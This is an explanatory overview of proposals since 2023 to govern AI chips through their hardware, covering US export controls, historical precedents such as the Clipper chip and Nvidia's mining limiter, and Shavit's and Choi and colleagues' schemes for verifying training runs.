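# How proposals to govern AI chips through their hardware have developed since 2023

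## AI chips, export controls and rules built into hardware

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a governance feature, built into an AI chip or attached to it, that reports on or limits the chip's use. An AI chip is a data-centre processor designed for AI calculations, such as the H100 from the American firm Nvidia. One mechanism might confirm that a chip is not in China, and another might stop a chip from working once its permission to run has expired. Since 2023, researchers, think tanks and American lawmakers have proposed many versions for two different purposes: checking that states or companies comply with an agreement about AI, and keeping chips away from buyers barred by a government.

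Proposals to govern AI chips through their hardware have used several names for the mechanisms involved. *Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, introduced the term "on-chip governance mechanisms". The same month, the RAND Corporation, another think tank, wrote of "hardware-enabled governance mechanisms". By December, CNAS had settled on "hardware-enabled mechanisms" in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). Engineers proposing a more ambitious device have since preferred "guarantees" to "mechanisms", while opponents often say "kill switch", whatever the device does. "Hardware-enabled mechanism" is the broadest of the technical terms because it includes features that sit beside the chip and features that may not withstand attack. This section uses it for all of them.

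### Why chips attract regulators

A training run produces an AI model from data, usually by computing across many chips at once. The number of operations in the run is its compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) estimates that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2023. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up most of the difference by spending more and running more chips together.

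Leading AI supercomputers are hard to hide because each needs a very large building and a power allocation. In early 2024 a leading one held tens of thousands of chips, and clusters have grown since. One that Amazon's cloud business announced around then had 20,000 H100s. At 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip machine, it would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. An owner could still try to hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial site.

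Chips are also easy to withhold. Whoever has a chip can stop others from using it, and the computing time one user takes is unavailable to anyone else. Data and algorithms are harder to withhold because anyone can copy them for free once they are published. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are also easy to count, and their speed and memory can be measured, whereas there is no good unit for a research team's talent.

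Only a few firms make AI chips, and a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk put the number of factories able to produce advanced ones at fewer than two dozen worldwide. American companies design most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates the advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines TSMC uses. The chips already carry unique numbers that are fairly hard to remove, so a government could keep a register of owners, much as it does for cars.

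A register would still not show what the chips are doing, which is the most important question. Most AI compute goes into running finished models for users, and Amazon's cloud business has put that share of its AI workload at 90%. A list of serial numbers or a satellite picture of a data centre looks the same whether the chips are running those models or training new ones. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* says that finding out would require data-centre owners to monitor and report how their computers are used, which raises obvious privacy problems. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are meant to get that information, or a useful part of it, from the chip itself.

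The case for governing chips has weaknesses. Compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Developers might also learn to train across many small sites or on consumer hardware. As an extreme case, Asterisk roughly estimated that about 10,000 laptops could train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in a month. The laptops would cost $24 million, whereas training the model on AI chips cost under $1 million by 2023. Using laptops would be very inefficient, but a developer cut off from better hardware might tolerate a good deal of inefficiency.

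### Security features that chips already have

The proposals since 2023 mostly reuse existing parts. CNAS reports that AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia all sell chips with many of the necessary features, which they added for commercial reasons. Most of these features depend on digital signatures. A signer uses a secret key to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key's holder signed it and that nobody has altered it since.

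Firmware is the low-level software that starts and runs a chip. The manufacturer signs each version, and at start-up a small piece of code that nobody can rewrite checks the signature before anything else loads. Firmware with a wrong or missing signature does not run. An iPhone checks applications in much the same way and will not install unauthorised ones. Signed firmware appeals to regulators because a user cannot remove a rule in it by swapping in a different version.

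**Remote attestation** is a signed report by which a chip proves its identity and the software it is running to a distant party. In a typical exchange, the distant party sends a fresh random number. The chip computes a short digital fingerprint of its software, signs the fingerprint and the random number together with a secret key unique to that chip, and returns the result. The signature shows which chip replied, the fingerprint shows what it was running, and the random number rules out a recording of an earlier reply. Many multiplayer games keep cheats out using the Trusted Platform Module, a security device in the player's computer which supports attestation.

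A **trusted execution environment** is a protected part of a processor whose code and data the machine's operator cannot read or change. Many phones compare fingerprints inside one, so that an application receives only the result of the comparison. Governance researchers are interested in combining these environments with attestation. A small program in the protected area could count the operations in a training run and send out a signed total, which an outsider could trust without seeing the developer's code or data. CNAS bases much of its argument on this, because it means verification can be done without secret monitoring or a back door.

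An operating licence is a digital key that must be renewed periodically, or the chip stops or slows. The manufacturer or a regulator could decline to renew the key if the owner had bought the chip illegally or refused a legally required check. Because the key expires by itself, nobody has to notice a missing report and act on it, as they would with attestation.

The technology behind these proposals is still unfinished. Commercial security features are mostly meant to stop thieves, hackers and cheats, and CNAS notes that their makers do not typically design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware in hand. A government laboratory with a smuggled chip could open the package, probe the circuits and try to extract the secret key. If it succeeded, it could sign false attestations on any computer.

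The proposals repeatedly describe two levels of protection against tampering. Tamper-proof hardware prevents interference, while tamper-evident hardware reveals that it has happened. Tamper-evident hardware is easier to build, but it helps only if someone later inspects it.

### What the US export controls restrict

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began requiring a licence to send the most powerful AI chips, and computers containing them, to China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) sets a "presumption of denial" for most applications, which in practice comes close to a ban. The rule also covers equipment for making advanced chips and goods for Chinese supercomputers. BIS justified the rule by citing China's use of advanced computing in weapons design, military planning and the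 surveillance of its citizens.

The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with versions for China, the A800 and H800, whose links between chips were slow enough to fall under the limit. It cut the speed of these links from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, according to *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises the US Congress.

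BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) closed this route by dropping link speed from the test. The test now uses "total processing performance", a score that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. The strictest controls cover data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more, and those that score 1,600 or more if their "performance density", roughly the score for each square millimetre of chip, is at least 5.92. BIS added density so that buyers could not collect many small chips instead. Exporters to China can notify BIS and wait 25 days for its review if they are selling somewhat weaker data-centre chips or the strongest gaming chips.

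The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to dozens more countries, because BIS had read credible reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. Most buyers in those countries have a presumption of approval, but companies headquartered in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, face a presumption of denial wherever they order from.

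Since then, the US has alternately loosened and tightened the controls. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from that January. Since January 2026, BIS has considered sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, with a 25% tariff, according to CRS's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). In November 2026, BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, but it also required licences for chips bound for data centres that provide significant computing to Chinese companies, and added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

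An export licence governs the sale of a chip, but the chip can still be moved afterwards. Diversion is the movement of a legally sold chip to a forbidden user or place, and smuggling is deliberate diversion. According to CNAS, a legitimate shipment usually goes to an approved buyer, then passes through a complicated series of transactions before someone re-exports it. In one reported case, the smuggler installed 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data centre to fool inspectors before sending the chips to China.

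Exporters are supposed to catch such buyers by checking them against the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of organisations. But setting up a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes days at most, while investigators may need years to expose it. CNAS wrote that, as of December 2024, neither exporters nor officials had a reliable way to know who held a chip once it had left the country.

Checking a chip's location would not detect a Chinese company renting computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, because the chip never moves. The November 2026 rule targets this practice, which some members of Congress regard as a large loophole in the controls, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

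### Treaty verification and export-control enforcement

A signed report from a chip could help enforce a treaty or an export ban. The technology may be nearly identical in both cases, but countries agree to a treaty's rules, whereas one government imposes an export ban on buyers in another country.

| | Treaty verification | Export-control enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Checked party | States that have joined an agreement on AI, and the companies developing AI under it | Whoever holds an exported chip, including people the exporter has never heard of |
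| Checker | The other parties, or an inspectorate that they all accept | The exporting government, probably with the manufacturer's help |
| Consent | Given in advance, in return for checks on everyone else | Perhaps given by a lawful buyer as a condition of sale; never by a smuggler |
| Failure | A forbidden training run goes unnoticed, or the checks expose a party's secrets | A chip works for a forbidden user, or in a forbidden country, and the government does not find out |

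How secure the hardware must be depends mostly on whether the chip's holder consents to oversight. A state that has signed an agreement wants the others to believe it is complying, so it has a reason to admit inspectors and keep its chips reporting. It may still cheat, but a broken seal or a chip that stopped reporting would count against it. Tamper-evident hardware could therefore be good enough, and CNAS says the same of any case where occasional physical inspections are possible. A smuggler won't admit inspectors, so a seal on a smuggled chip is of little use. Either the chip must withstand attack on its own, or someone must know it exists and expect it to report, so that they notice when it doesn't.

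Enforcing export controls and verifying a treaty on training runs also require different information. For export controls, it may be enough to know which country a chip is in, which reveals little about the owner's business. Verifying a treaty requires evidence about the computation itself, which AI companies guard more closely than almost anything else. Researchers working on treaties have therefore long sought proofs that reveal only that a run kept to the rules.

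Export controls and treaties also differ in how much error they can tolerate. A scheme that catches half of all diverted chips is still useful for export controls, because it makes smuggling slower and more expensive. A treaty could still work if a few hundred chips went missing, since a frontier training run takes tens of thousands, but a single hidden cluster might defeat its purpose if it were large enough. False alarms do damage in both settings, because they can shut down a paying customer's chips or lead one government to accuse another.

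The same document has often covered both export-control enforcement and international agreements. CNAS presented enforcement as the promising near-term use and agreements as a later use of the same hardware. BIS also combined the two purposes in October 2023, when it asked for comments on chips that could limit the training of large models and might in return be exempt from some controls. Domestic law falls between the two. President Biden's executive order of that month required American developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Companies must obey such an order, but settling a dispute would take a trustworthy count of the operations in the run, which is the kind of evidence a treaty inspector would want. A chip that can only confirm which country it is in cannot provide that count.

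## Forerunners before 2023

Governments and manufacturers tried to control what buyers did with computing hardware long before anyone proposed doing so for AI. Some of those attempts directly influenced the proposals that began in 2023, while others only resemble them.

### Conditions on exported supercomputers

In the 1980s and 1990s the United States let some foreign buyers have supercomputers if they used them only for an approved purpose, and not to design nuclear weapons or missiles. A "security safeguard plan" attached to the export licence set out the conditions. It could require the buyer to keep usage logs and have security staff inspect them daily. Applicants also had to tell the government who would use the machine remotely, where those people were and how much of its computing power they could use. BIS's November 2026 rule on rented chips deals with much the same problem of remote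 access.

Cray, the leading American supercomputer maker, sold its machine number 1205 to India, which had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and was testing missiles able to carry a warhead. Company officials said the sale included enough safeguards to prevent diversion, according to an account on a Cray history site, *delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery* (2021). These safeguards were part of the sale and were not built into the computer, which would have run a weapons calculation like any other.

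Officials checked on exported computers by visiting them. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, reviewed these checks in *Export Controls* (1999). It reported that the Commerce Department described all 104 of its completed checks as favourable, meaning that someone had seen the computer and found nothing at odds with the licence. One unfinished check had found two computers that might have gone to a military user. Another 286 exports, nearly two-thirds of them to China, still awaited a visit, and the law set no deadline for checking them. Even a completed visit revealed little about what the computer had been calculating.

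In 1998 GAO suggested something closer to a hardware-enabled mechanism. Buyers could order a computer below the licensing limit and expand it later. To prevent such upgrades, GAO urged the government to consider making exporters physically modify computers bound for higher-risk countries, which included China and India. The Commerce and Defense Departments never examined the option, but GAO's website lists the recommendation as implemented.

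Some machine-tool licences went further than the supercomputer ones. *Digitizing Export Controls*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes licences that restricted what a tool could make. Some also required the user to print out what the machine was doing, and the printouts went to BIS for review. A chip that signs reports of its own activity would provide a similar record electronically.

Ordinary computers soon exceeded the thresholds in the supercomputer controls. The 1995 rules defined a high-performance computer as one reaching 2,000 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. By 1999 American companies planned to sell single chips above that figure within months, according to an official review published by BIS. Robert Johnston wrote in *The Nonproliferation Review* that buyers could also reach supercomputer speeds with widely available parallel-processing technology.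 GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the control system ineffective. In 2023, BIS added performance density to its test for AI chips to guard against a similar parallel-processing workaround.

There is little sign that these safeguards inspired the first AI proposals. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) drew instead on arms treaties, nuclear inspections and the chip export controls of the time.

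### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents troops from using a nuclear weapon until someone with authority gives them the code. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (June 1962), President Kennedy decided to buy these locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) writes that the locks are supposed to stop terrorists, enemy countries and rogue American troops, among others, but notes that the original worry was America's own allies.

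The Joint Chiefs of Staff had doubts about the locks. They argued that no single device could make weapons both safer and more ready for use, and they cared more about readiness. Engineers at Sandia, a weapons laboratory, first called the locks "Prescribed Action Links", but officials changed "prescribed" to the softer "permissive" in the hope of placating the armed forces.

The locks on nuclear weapons have a reputation for being hard to bypass. Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing one to removing a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. The locks appear to have prevented unauthorised use, which is what an operating licence for an AI chip is supposed to do. But soldiers also guard nuclear weapons around the clock, and nobody would protect a smuggled AI chip from its holder.

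Another difference is that very little about how the locks work is public. That secrecy suits a country protecting its own arsenal but would not suit a treaty, because each party would want to examine the other's design for hidden functions. Shavit's nuclear model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. In hindsight, chip licences resemble weapon locks, but it is harder to show that the locks influenced them.

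### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but leave the government a way to listen. Each chip had its own secret key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of a copy of it. During a call, the chip sent a short extra field along with the encrypted speech. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves of the chip's key and use them to recover the call's key from that field.

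Using the chip was voluntary, and few people chose to. Civil-liberties groups objected to the stored keys. Foreign customers had no reason to buy telephones that the US government could tap, and anyone who objected could use encryption software that did not store a key for the government. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could keep the encryption working while sending a false field, which prevented the police from decrypting the communications. By 1996 the chip was effectively defunct.

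Later mentions of Clipper came mostly from critics of AI chip mechanisms rather than from their designers. The comparison is inexact, because Clipper would have exposed the contents of private calls, while a chip that reports its country or a count of operations reveals much less. Still, Clipper failed commercially as well as technically. Buyers had alternatives, and a flaw in the chip's rules let users have its encryption without the oversight. Foreign customers could likewise resist an AI chip with unwelcome controls if a rival sold a comparable chip without them.

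### Trusted computing and rights management

Intel, IBM, Microsoft and two other computer companies founded an alliance in 1999 to put security hardware into ordinary PCs. Its best-known product is the Trusted Platform Module, which brought remote attestation to the mass market. Critics such as Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, warned that media and software companies could use attestation to refuse service to any computer running programs they disliked. Microsoft announced a much more ambitious system, code-named Palladium, in 2002 and later shelved most of it. The modules remained in use, and Windows 11 has required one since its release in 2021.

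Film and music companies wanted such hardware for digital rights management, which restricts what customers can do with a work they have bought. These restrictions are hard to enforce because the seller has to give the key to the customers it wants to restrict. A DVD player, for example, has to contain the key that unlocks the film. Programmers broke the encryption on DVDs in 1999, and other people could then decrypt DVDs by running their program.

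Proposals to govern AI chips draw directly on earlier technology for controlling computers and software. CNAS pointed to Trusted Platform Modules in its 2024 report and compared the operating licence it proposed with the product keys that unlock commercial software. The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) wrote that hardware-enabled mechanisms are conceptually very similar to rights management. Rohlf added that Intel had already tried selling processors with functions that it could switch on remotely.

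Rohlf's main concern was how the cost of an attack grows with the number of chips. If every chip has the same software flaw, whoever finds it can unlock all of them cheaply, as happened with DVDs. The cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of chips if an attacker must use custom equipment to extract a different key from each one. Rohlf thought a mechanism would have to be nearly perfect to have long-term value. The iPhone's security hardware has held up fairly well, but this did not reassure him much, because a government trying to defeat an export control would spend far more than anyone spends on unlocking a phone.

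### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia tried a control of this kind on its own graphics processors in February 2021. Cryptocurrency miners were buying up its gaming cards, so it made the new GeForce RTX 3060 mine Ethereum at half speed. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, described the limit as essentially a rights-management system. It relied on the chip, its firmware and its driver, the software an operating system uses to control the card. A company spokesman had said that a "secure handshake" between the three prevented anyone from removing the limit (Tom's Guide, *Nvidia GeForce RTX 3060 mining limiter has an embarrassingly easy workaround*, 2021).

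A month later Nvidia accidentally removed the RTX 3060's limit on Ethereum mining. It had released a developer driver containing internal code that lifted the limit in some configurations, according to a statement in HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating. It also put limiters on later cards, and miners had found ways around those by 2022, a few months before Ethereum stopped using mining.

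The first failure did little harm because, as Tom's Guide pointed out, the card had sold out instantly anyway, so freeing it for miners hardly changed the shortage. It is worrying for governance because nobody had to defeat the handshake. The cards accepted the faulty software because it came from Nvidia. Digital signatures block outsiders' code but don't protect against a mistake by the company that signs.

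Shavit cites the limiter as an example of firmware that enforces a rule on a graphics processor, making it one of the few hardware controls with a documented link to the AI proposals. Shavit also recommends "anti-rollback" protection, which stops a user from reinstalling an older signed version of the firmware that lacks the rule. A manufacturer could then retire a bad release if it could also make owners install the replacement.

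### Chips in the AI literature

In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Hwang (2018) examined who made AI chips and where. Hwang complained that most accounts of AI treated computing power only as a quantity that had grown large enough for recent breakthroughs. Hwang argued that hardware gives governments a "tangible point of control" because its production is more centralised than that of software or data, easier to monitor and less able to escape regulation. Hwang also expected AI to become a flashpoint in the economic rivalry between the United States and China.

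Hwang mostly had familiar tools in mind, such as export controls, trade policy and support for domestic chipmakers. New standards might also favour particular chip designs. Hwang did not propose that chips check or report on their own use. He also warned that the opportunity might not last, because methods that learn from fewer examples could reduce the need for computing power. Shavit cites Hwang's paper as early work in the field.

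Two years later, in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Miles Brundage and colleagues (2020) moved from the supply of chips to their features. The report grew out of a 2019 workshop and examined how AI developers could make claims about their work that outsiders could check. It recommended that industry and universities develop security features for AI chips. Trusted execution environments were then available on general-purpose processors but not on specialised AI hardware. In one test on an ordinary processor, training inside such an environment took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data instead of 12.3, and the model's final accuracy was 90.8% instead of 92.4%. Designers of AI chips might also have to pay for new security work with every generation. Brundage and colleagues thought it especially promising that a chip might use remote attestation to guarantee that a model would never leave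 it.

Brundage and colleagues also wanted at least one AI laboratory to account in great detail for the compute used in a single project. An auditor could then compare the total with the laboratory's available computing power and ask about any large gap. Compute is hard to count because training mixes calculations of different numerical precision, and an operation on 8-bit numbers needs much less hardware than one on 64-bit numbers. Projects can also start from models that someone else has trained, which complicates the count. Brundage and colleagues did not ask for comprehensive reporting from everyone, and did not say who should see the results.

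All this assumed a developer who wanted to be believed. Brundage and colleagues did not work out how an inspector would catch a developer hiding a training run. Their influence can still be traced, because several of them, including Brundage, co-wrote *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* in 2024.

### Proof of learning

The most direct technical forerunner of the 2023 work came from research on model theft. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) addressed how a company could prove that it had trained a model if a thief claimed the model as their own. It also covered how a company that hires outside computers for training could check that they did the work.

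Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. At each step, the computer measures the model's error on a batch of data and changes the weights to reduce that error. Under proof of learning, the trainer keeps a log of the starting weights, the order of the batches and copies of the weights saved along the way. A verifier picks some of the saved copies, repeats the steps that followed each one and compares the result with the next copy in the log.

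*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) writes the test as follows:

*d*(θ<sub>*i*+1</sub>, *g*(θ<sub>*i*</sub>, *x*<sub>*i*</sub>)) ≤ ε

Here θ<sub>*i*</sub> is one saved set of weights, *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the data the trainer used next, and *g* is the training rule. Applying *g* to θ<sub>*i*</sub> and *x*<sub>*i*</sub> must give weights within a distance ε of the next saved set, θ<sub>*i*+1</sub>. The verifier must allow this margin because repeating the same steps on real hardware gives slightly different results.

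A thief who has a model's finished weights still lacks the training steps that produced them. Jia and colleagues argue that reconstructing such steps backwards takes at least as much computing as training the model did. An honest trainer gets the log of these steps with almost no extra effort, and a verifier can save effort by repeating only a sample of them.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* mentions that the verifier could be a regulator, and Shavit acknowledges drawing heavily on proof of learning. But a regulator faces a different kind of cheat. Jia and colleagues count a forgery as dishonest only if it takes less computing than the original training, which makes sense for a thief who wants to avoid the expense of training a model. A government hiding a forbidden run might be willing to use twice as much. It could also work from the true log, which a thief would not have. The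 method was already in doubt even for its original purpose, because other researchers had found ways to forge logs that passed the original test.

Even an unforgeable log would not have accounted for all of a company's chips. A company with 10,000 AI chips could produce a perfect proof for a permitted training run that had used 2,000 of them, and an inspector would learn nothing about the other 8,000. Remote attestation could identify the software on each chip, but it would not connect a month of the chip's work to a particular model. Neither method would uncover chips that the company had never declared. Inspectors needed a protocol that tied every chip to the training runs it had worked on and checked those runs against an agreed rule, and Shavit proposed one in March 2023.

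## Shavit's 2023 scheme for verifying training runs

Shavit, then a doctoral researcher at Harvard, wanted governments to be able to enforce rules on large training runs at home and check that other countries were complying with an agreement about them. The scheme is meant to give a government high confidence that nobody has used large numbers of AI chips for a forbidden run. It does not apply to consumer devices, and it is designed to keep developers' models, data and training settings secret. The "Chinchilla" in the paper's title is a language model the AI company DeepMind described in 2022.

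A country that limits its own AI development may fall behind, so it will want evidence that its rivals have accepted the same limits. Testing the rivals' public products would not provide it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that such tests miss models kept private, and that a dishonest developer might recognise a test and fake the answers. A large training run is harder to deny, because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. If those chips kept records that their owner could not alter, an inspector could check the records long after the run had ended.

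### The agreement and the expected cheat

The scheme has two parties. The "Prover" owns the chips and may be a company or a country answering for its companies. The "Verifier" is a government or an inspectorate. The scheme assumes the Prover has agreed to be checked, because it has to run the right firmware, keep records and admit inspectors.

Shavit assumes that the Prover is a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for someone who will cheat only if they expect to get away with it. Inspectors therefore need only a good chance of finding one chip that took part in a forbidden run, and don't have to stop the run or find every chip involved. The assumption fits a government that values the agreement much better than one that thinks a few months' lead in AI is worth being caught for.

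A cheat could use declared chips for a secret run, or report the run but lie about what it involved. It could also disable the chips' record-keeping or acquire chips that the inspectors don't know about. The scheme has a countermeasure for each of these, on the chip, in the data centre or in the supply chain.

The rules could cover more than the size of a run, because inspectors could also test claims about its data, code and results. An agreement might forbid training on examples of cyberattacks, for example, or require safety tests for any model above a certain size. The scheme doesn't help with deciding which rules would reduce the danger.

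### Fingerprints from the chip

Firmware on each AI chip would occasionally take a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory. A frontier model is too big for one chip, so the snapshot usually contains only part of the model. The firmware then computes a hash of that part, a short fingerprint. Changing a single weight gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the weights. The chip stores the fingerprint or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.

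Fingerprints reveal nothing useful about a model, but they prevent a developer that trained a forbidden model from later credibly claiming that the chip held a different one. To support that claim, the developer would need to find other weights with the same fingerprint.

The scheme works only if the owner cannot replace the firmware, erase the fingerprints or forge the chip's signature. The chip must also take snapshots at unpredictable times, or the owner could clear the forbidden model from memory just beforehand. In 2023, secure start-up and remote attestation already provided part of what the scheme needed, but the snapshot function still had to be built.

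### Explaining the fingerprints

For every training run, the developer keeps a "training transcript". It resembles the log in proof of learning and holds everything needed to repeat the run, including the data, the code and the saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints. It stays with the developer until an inspection calls for it. An inspection would go roughly as follows:

1. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register and collect their fingerprints.
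2. The developer identifies the run behind each fingerprint and loads its transcript onto a secure computer.
3. The computer confirms that weights in the transcript produce the same fingerprint.
4. It tests whether the declared data and code would really have led to those weights, for example by repeating parts of the training.
5. It checks the run against the agreed rules and reports whether it complied.

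In the earlier example, a company has 10,000 AI chips and a perfect proof for a permitted run on 2,000 of them. Inspectors could now also pick any of the other 8,000. If one held a fingerprint that no permitted run could explain, they would have evidence of a run that was not permitted.

The transcript contains nearly everything a competitor would want to steal. In theory, the developer could keep the transcript private and supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shavit considered these proofs too inefficient for large training runs and suggested that the two sides instead agree on a neutral computing cluster they both trust. The cluster would check the transcript and release only the verdict. Each side would need to believe that the other had not tampered with the cluster, which would be difficult for rival governments.

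The fourth step is the hardest. Shavit named it the "Proof-of-Training-Transcript" problem, defined what a solution would have to do, and left finding one to later research.

### Chips missing from the register

Random inspections cannot catch a chip that isn't on the register. Shavit therefore proposed monitoring the supply chain so that nobody could build up a large stock of untracked chips. Inspectors would start at the few factories that make advanced chips, record the chips produced, and follow them through each sale until someone scraps them. Owners would have to show that their chips were still at their registered locations.

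This part of the scheme needs little from the chip beyond an identity that is hard to remove or copy, and it reveals who owns how many chips but not what the chips are used for. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also preferred tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because such sites may be difficult to find and developers may learn to spread one large training run across many small sites.

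### How many chips to inspect

A large run involves so many chips that inspectors need to check only a small sample. Suppose that a share *f* of all registered chips took part in a forbidden run and that each recorded a fingerprint of it. If inspectors pick *n* chips independently at random, the chance that they miss the run every time is

(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *f* at 1%, 299 samples give a 95% chance of detection, and 459 give a 99% chance. The total number of chips makes no difference if the share stays the same, so 299 samples would be enough for a country with 50,000 chips or five million.

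But the more chips a country has, the smaller the share used by a given training run, and the more samples inspectors need to catch it. Chinchilla has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training it took about 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. An H100 working at 40% of its top speed would need about 17,000 days for this, so 570 of them could finish in a month. To have a 95% chance of catching that run, inspectors would need about 525 samples in a country with 100,000 chips and about 5,250 in a country with a million. A developer trying to avoid detection could instead use 57 chips for 300 days, which would multiply the number of samples needed by ten.

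Shavit's own estimates account for the size of the run and how often chips record snapshots. They assume that a chip records 0.1 snapshots a day, or one every ten days on average, so it might join and leave a forbidden run between snapshots. If snapshots come at random times, a chip that works on the run for *t* days records at least one with probability 1 − e<sup>−0.1*t*</sup>. That probability is 95% for a month, 63% for ten days and about 10% for a single day. If 1% of chips took part for ten days each, inspectors would need 473 samples instead of 299.

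A cheat would hide the run better by using a few chips for a long time than by rotating it quickly among many. With rotation, the run would still take 17,000 chip-days and leave about 1,700 snapshots on average, but these would be spread over more chips, which would give inspectors more chances to find one.

One of the paper's cases requires 232,000 samples a year. Shavit estimates that this would take about 232 inspectors, each handling around 1,000 chips a year, or four per working day. If they took all the samples in one round, they would have a 95% chance of catching a run that had left fingerprints on only 13 chips per million. A few hundred inspectors is a plausible staff for an international agreement, but this estimate doesn't include checking the transcripts.

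The formula also assumes that each chip is chosen independently. If inspectors took all 299 samples from one building to save on travel, they would learn very little about chips in other buildings. Honest developers would also have to keep good records of minor experiments, because an inspector might pick a chip that was used for one.

### Proving what data a model learned from

Four months later, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) took up part of the unsolved step in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, asking how a developer could prove which data had produced a given model. The inspector receives the whole transcript, including the checkpoints, and has to detect whether the developer used data other than what it declared. Repeating the entire run would test this, but a government that did so routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers it audited.

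Their first tool fixes the random choices at the start of training. The developer hashes every piece of training data, combines these hashes with a random number of its own, and hashes the result to get a "seed". The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of the data gives a new seed, and therefore new initial weights and an unrelated order. This blocks two known ways to forge a log of training: starting from weights close to the finished model, and arranging the data so that each step moves the weights in the direction the forger wants.

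The second tool exploits a habit of language models that Choi and colleagues believed nobody had documented before. A model remembers the data it has just seen better than other data, and the effect then fades. They measure memorisation of an example *d* by a model with weights *W* as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = (average loss on held-out data) − (loss on *d*)

"Loss" is the model's prediction error, and held-out data is similar data that the developer kept out of training. If a developer claims to have trained on certain data between the fourth and fifth checkpoints, memorisation of that data should rise sharply from the fourth to the fifth. An inspector can test this on 1% of the data without doing any training.

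Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also used published checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to one billion weights. They then tried to cheat in four ways.

| Attack | What the developer does | How the tests fared |
|---|---|---|
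| Gluing | Joins the start of one run to the end of another | The weights jump at the join, and memory of earlier data stops abruptly |
| Interpolation | Fills that jump with invented checkpoints | The invented checkpoints show no memory of the declared data |
| Addition | Trains on extra, undeclared data | Memorisation tests miss it; changes in the weights and repeated training reveal it |
| Subtraction | Skips some of the declared data | A memorisation test separates honest training from skipping as little as 5% |

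The memorisation tests cannot detect undeclared data because the inspector cannot test for data it has never seen. In experiments, Choi and colleagues increased the data in one segment of the run, either by 50% with web text or by 5% with computer code. The weights then changed by a suspicious amount in that segment. When the researchers repeated the training with only the declared data, the resulting weights were measurably far from the reported ones.

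The subtraction test measures how often the model's memory of an example has grown unusually little, first among the declared examples and then among held-out ones. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a rough upper limit on the share of declared data that the developer skipped. The limit was tight for GPT-2 and the larger Pythia models but not for the smallest. The memorisation effect also grew clearer with model size. Both results are encouraging for frontier models, but the largest model tested had only a billion weights, and the effect weakened near the end of training.

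The new tests require about 1.3% as much computing as the original run. That figure excludes repeating segments of the run, which inspectors would still need to do when something looked wrong and for a random sample. They would also need hardware that can reproduce a segment.

A developer could still add a modest amount of data in a few segments without being detected, which might be enough to plant a hidden weakness in the model. It might also combine several attacks, or report a false learning rate (the size of each training step) to disguise a large change in the weights. Choi and colleagues presented their methods as an opening proposal, without a proof of security. They also assumed the inspector could see everything and would keep it secret, so the methods still needed something like the neutral cluster.

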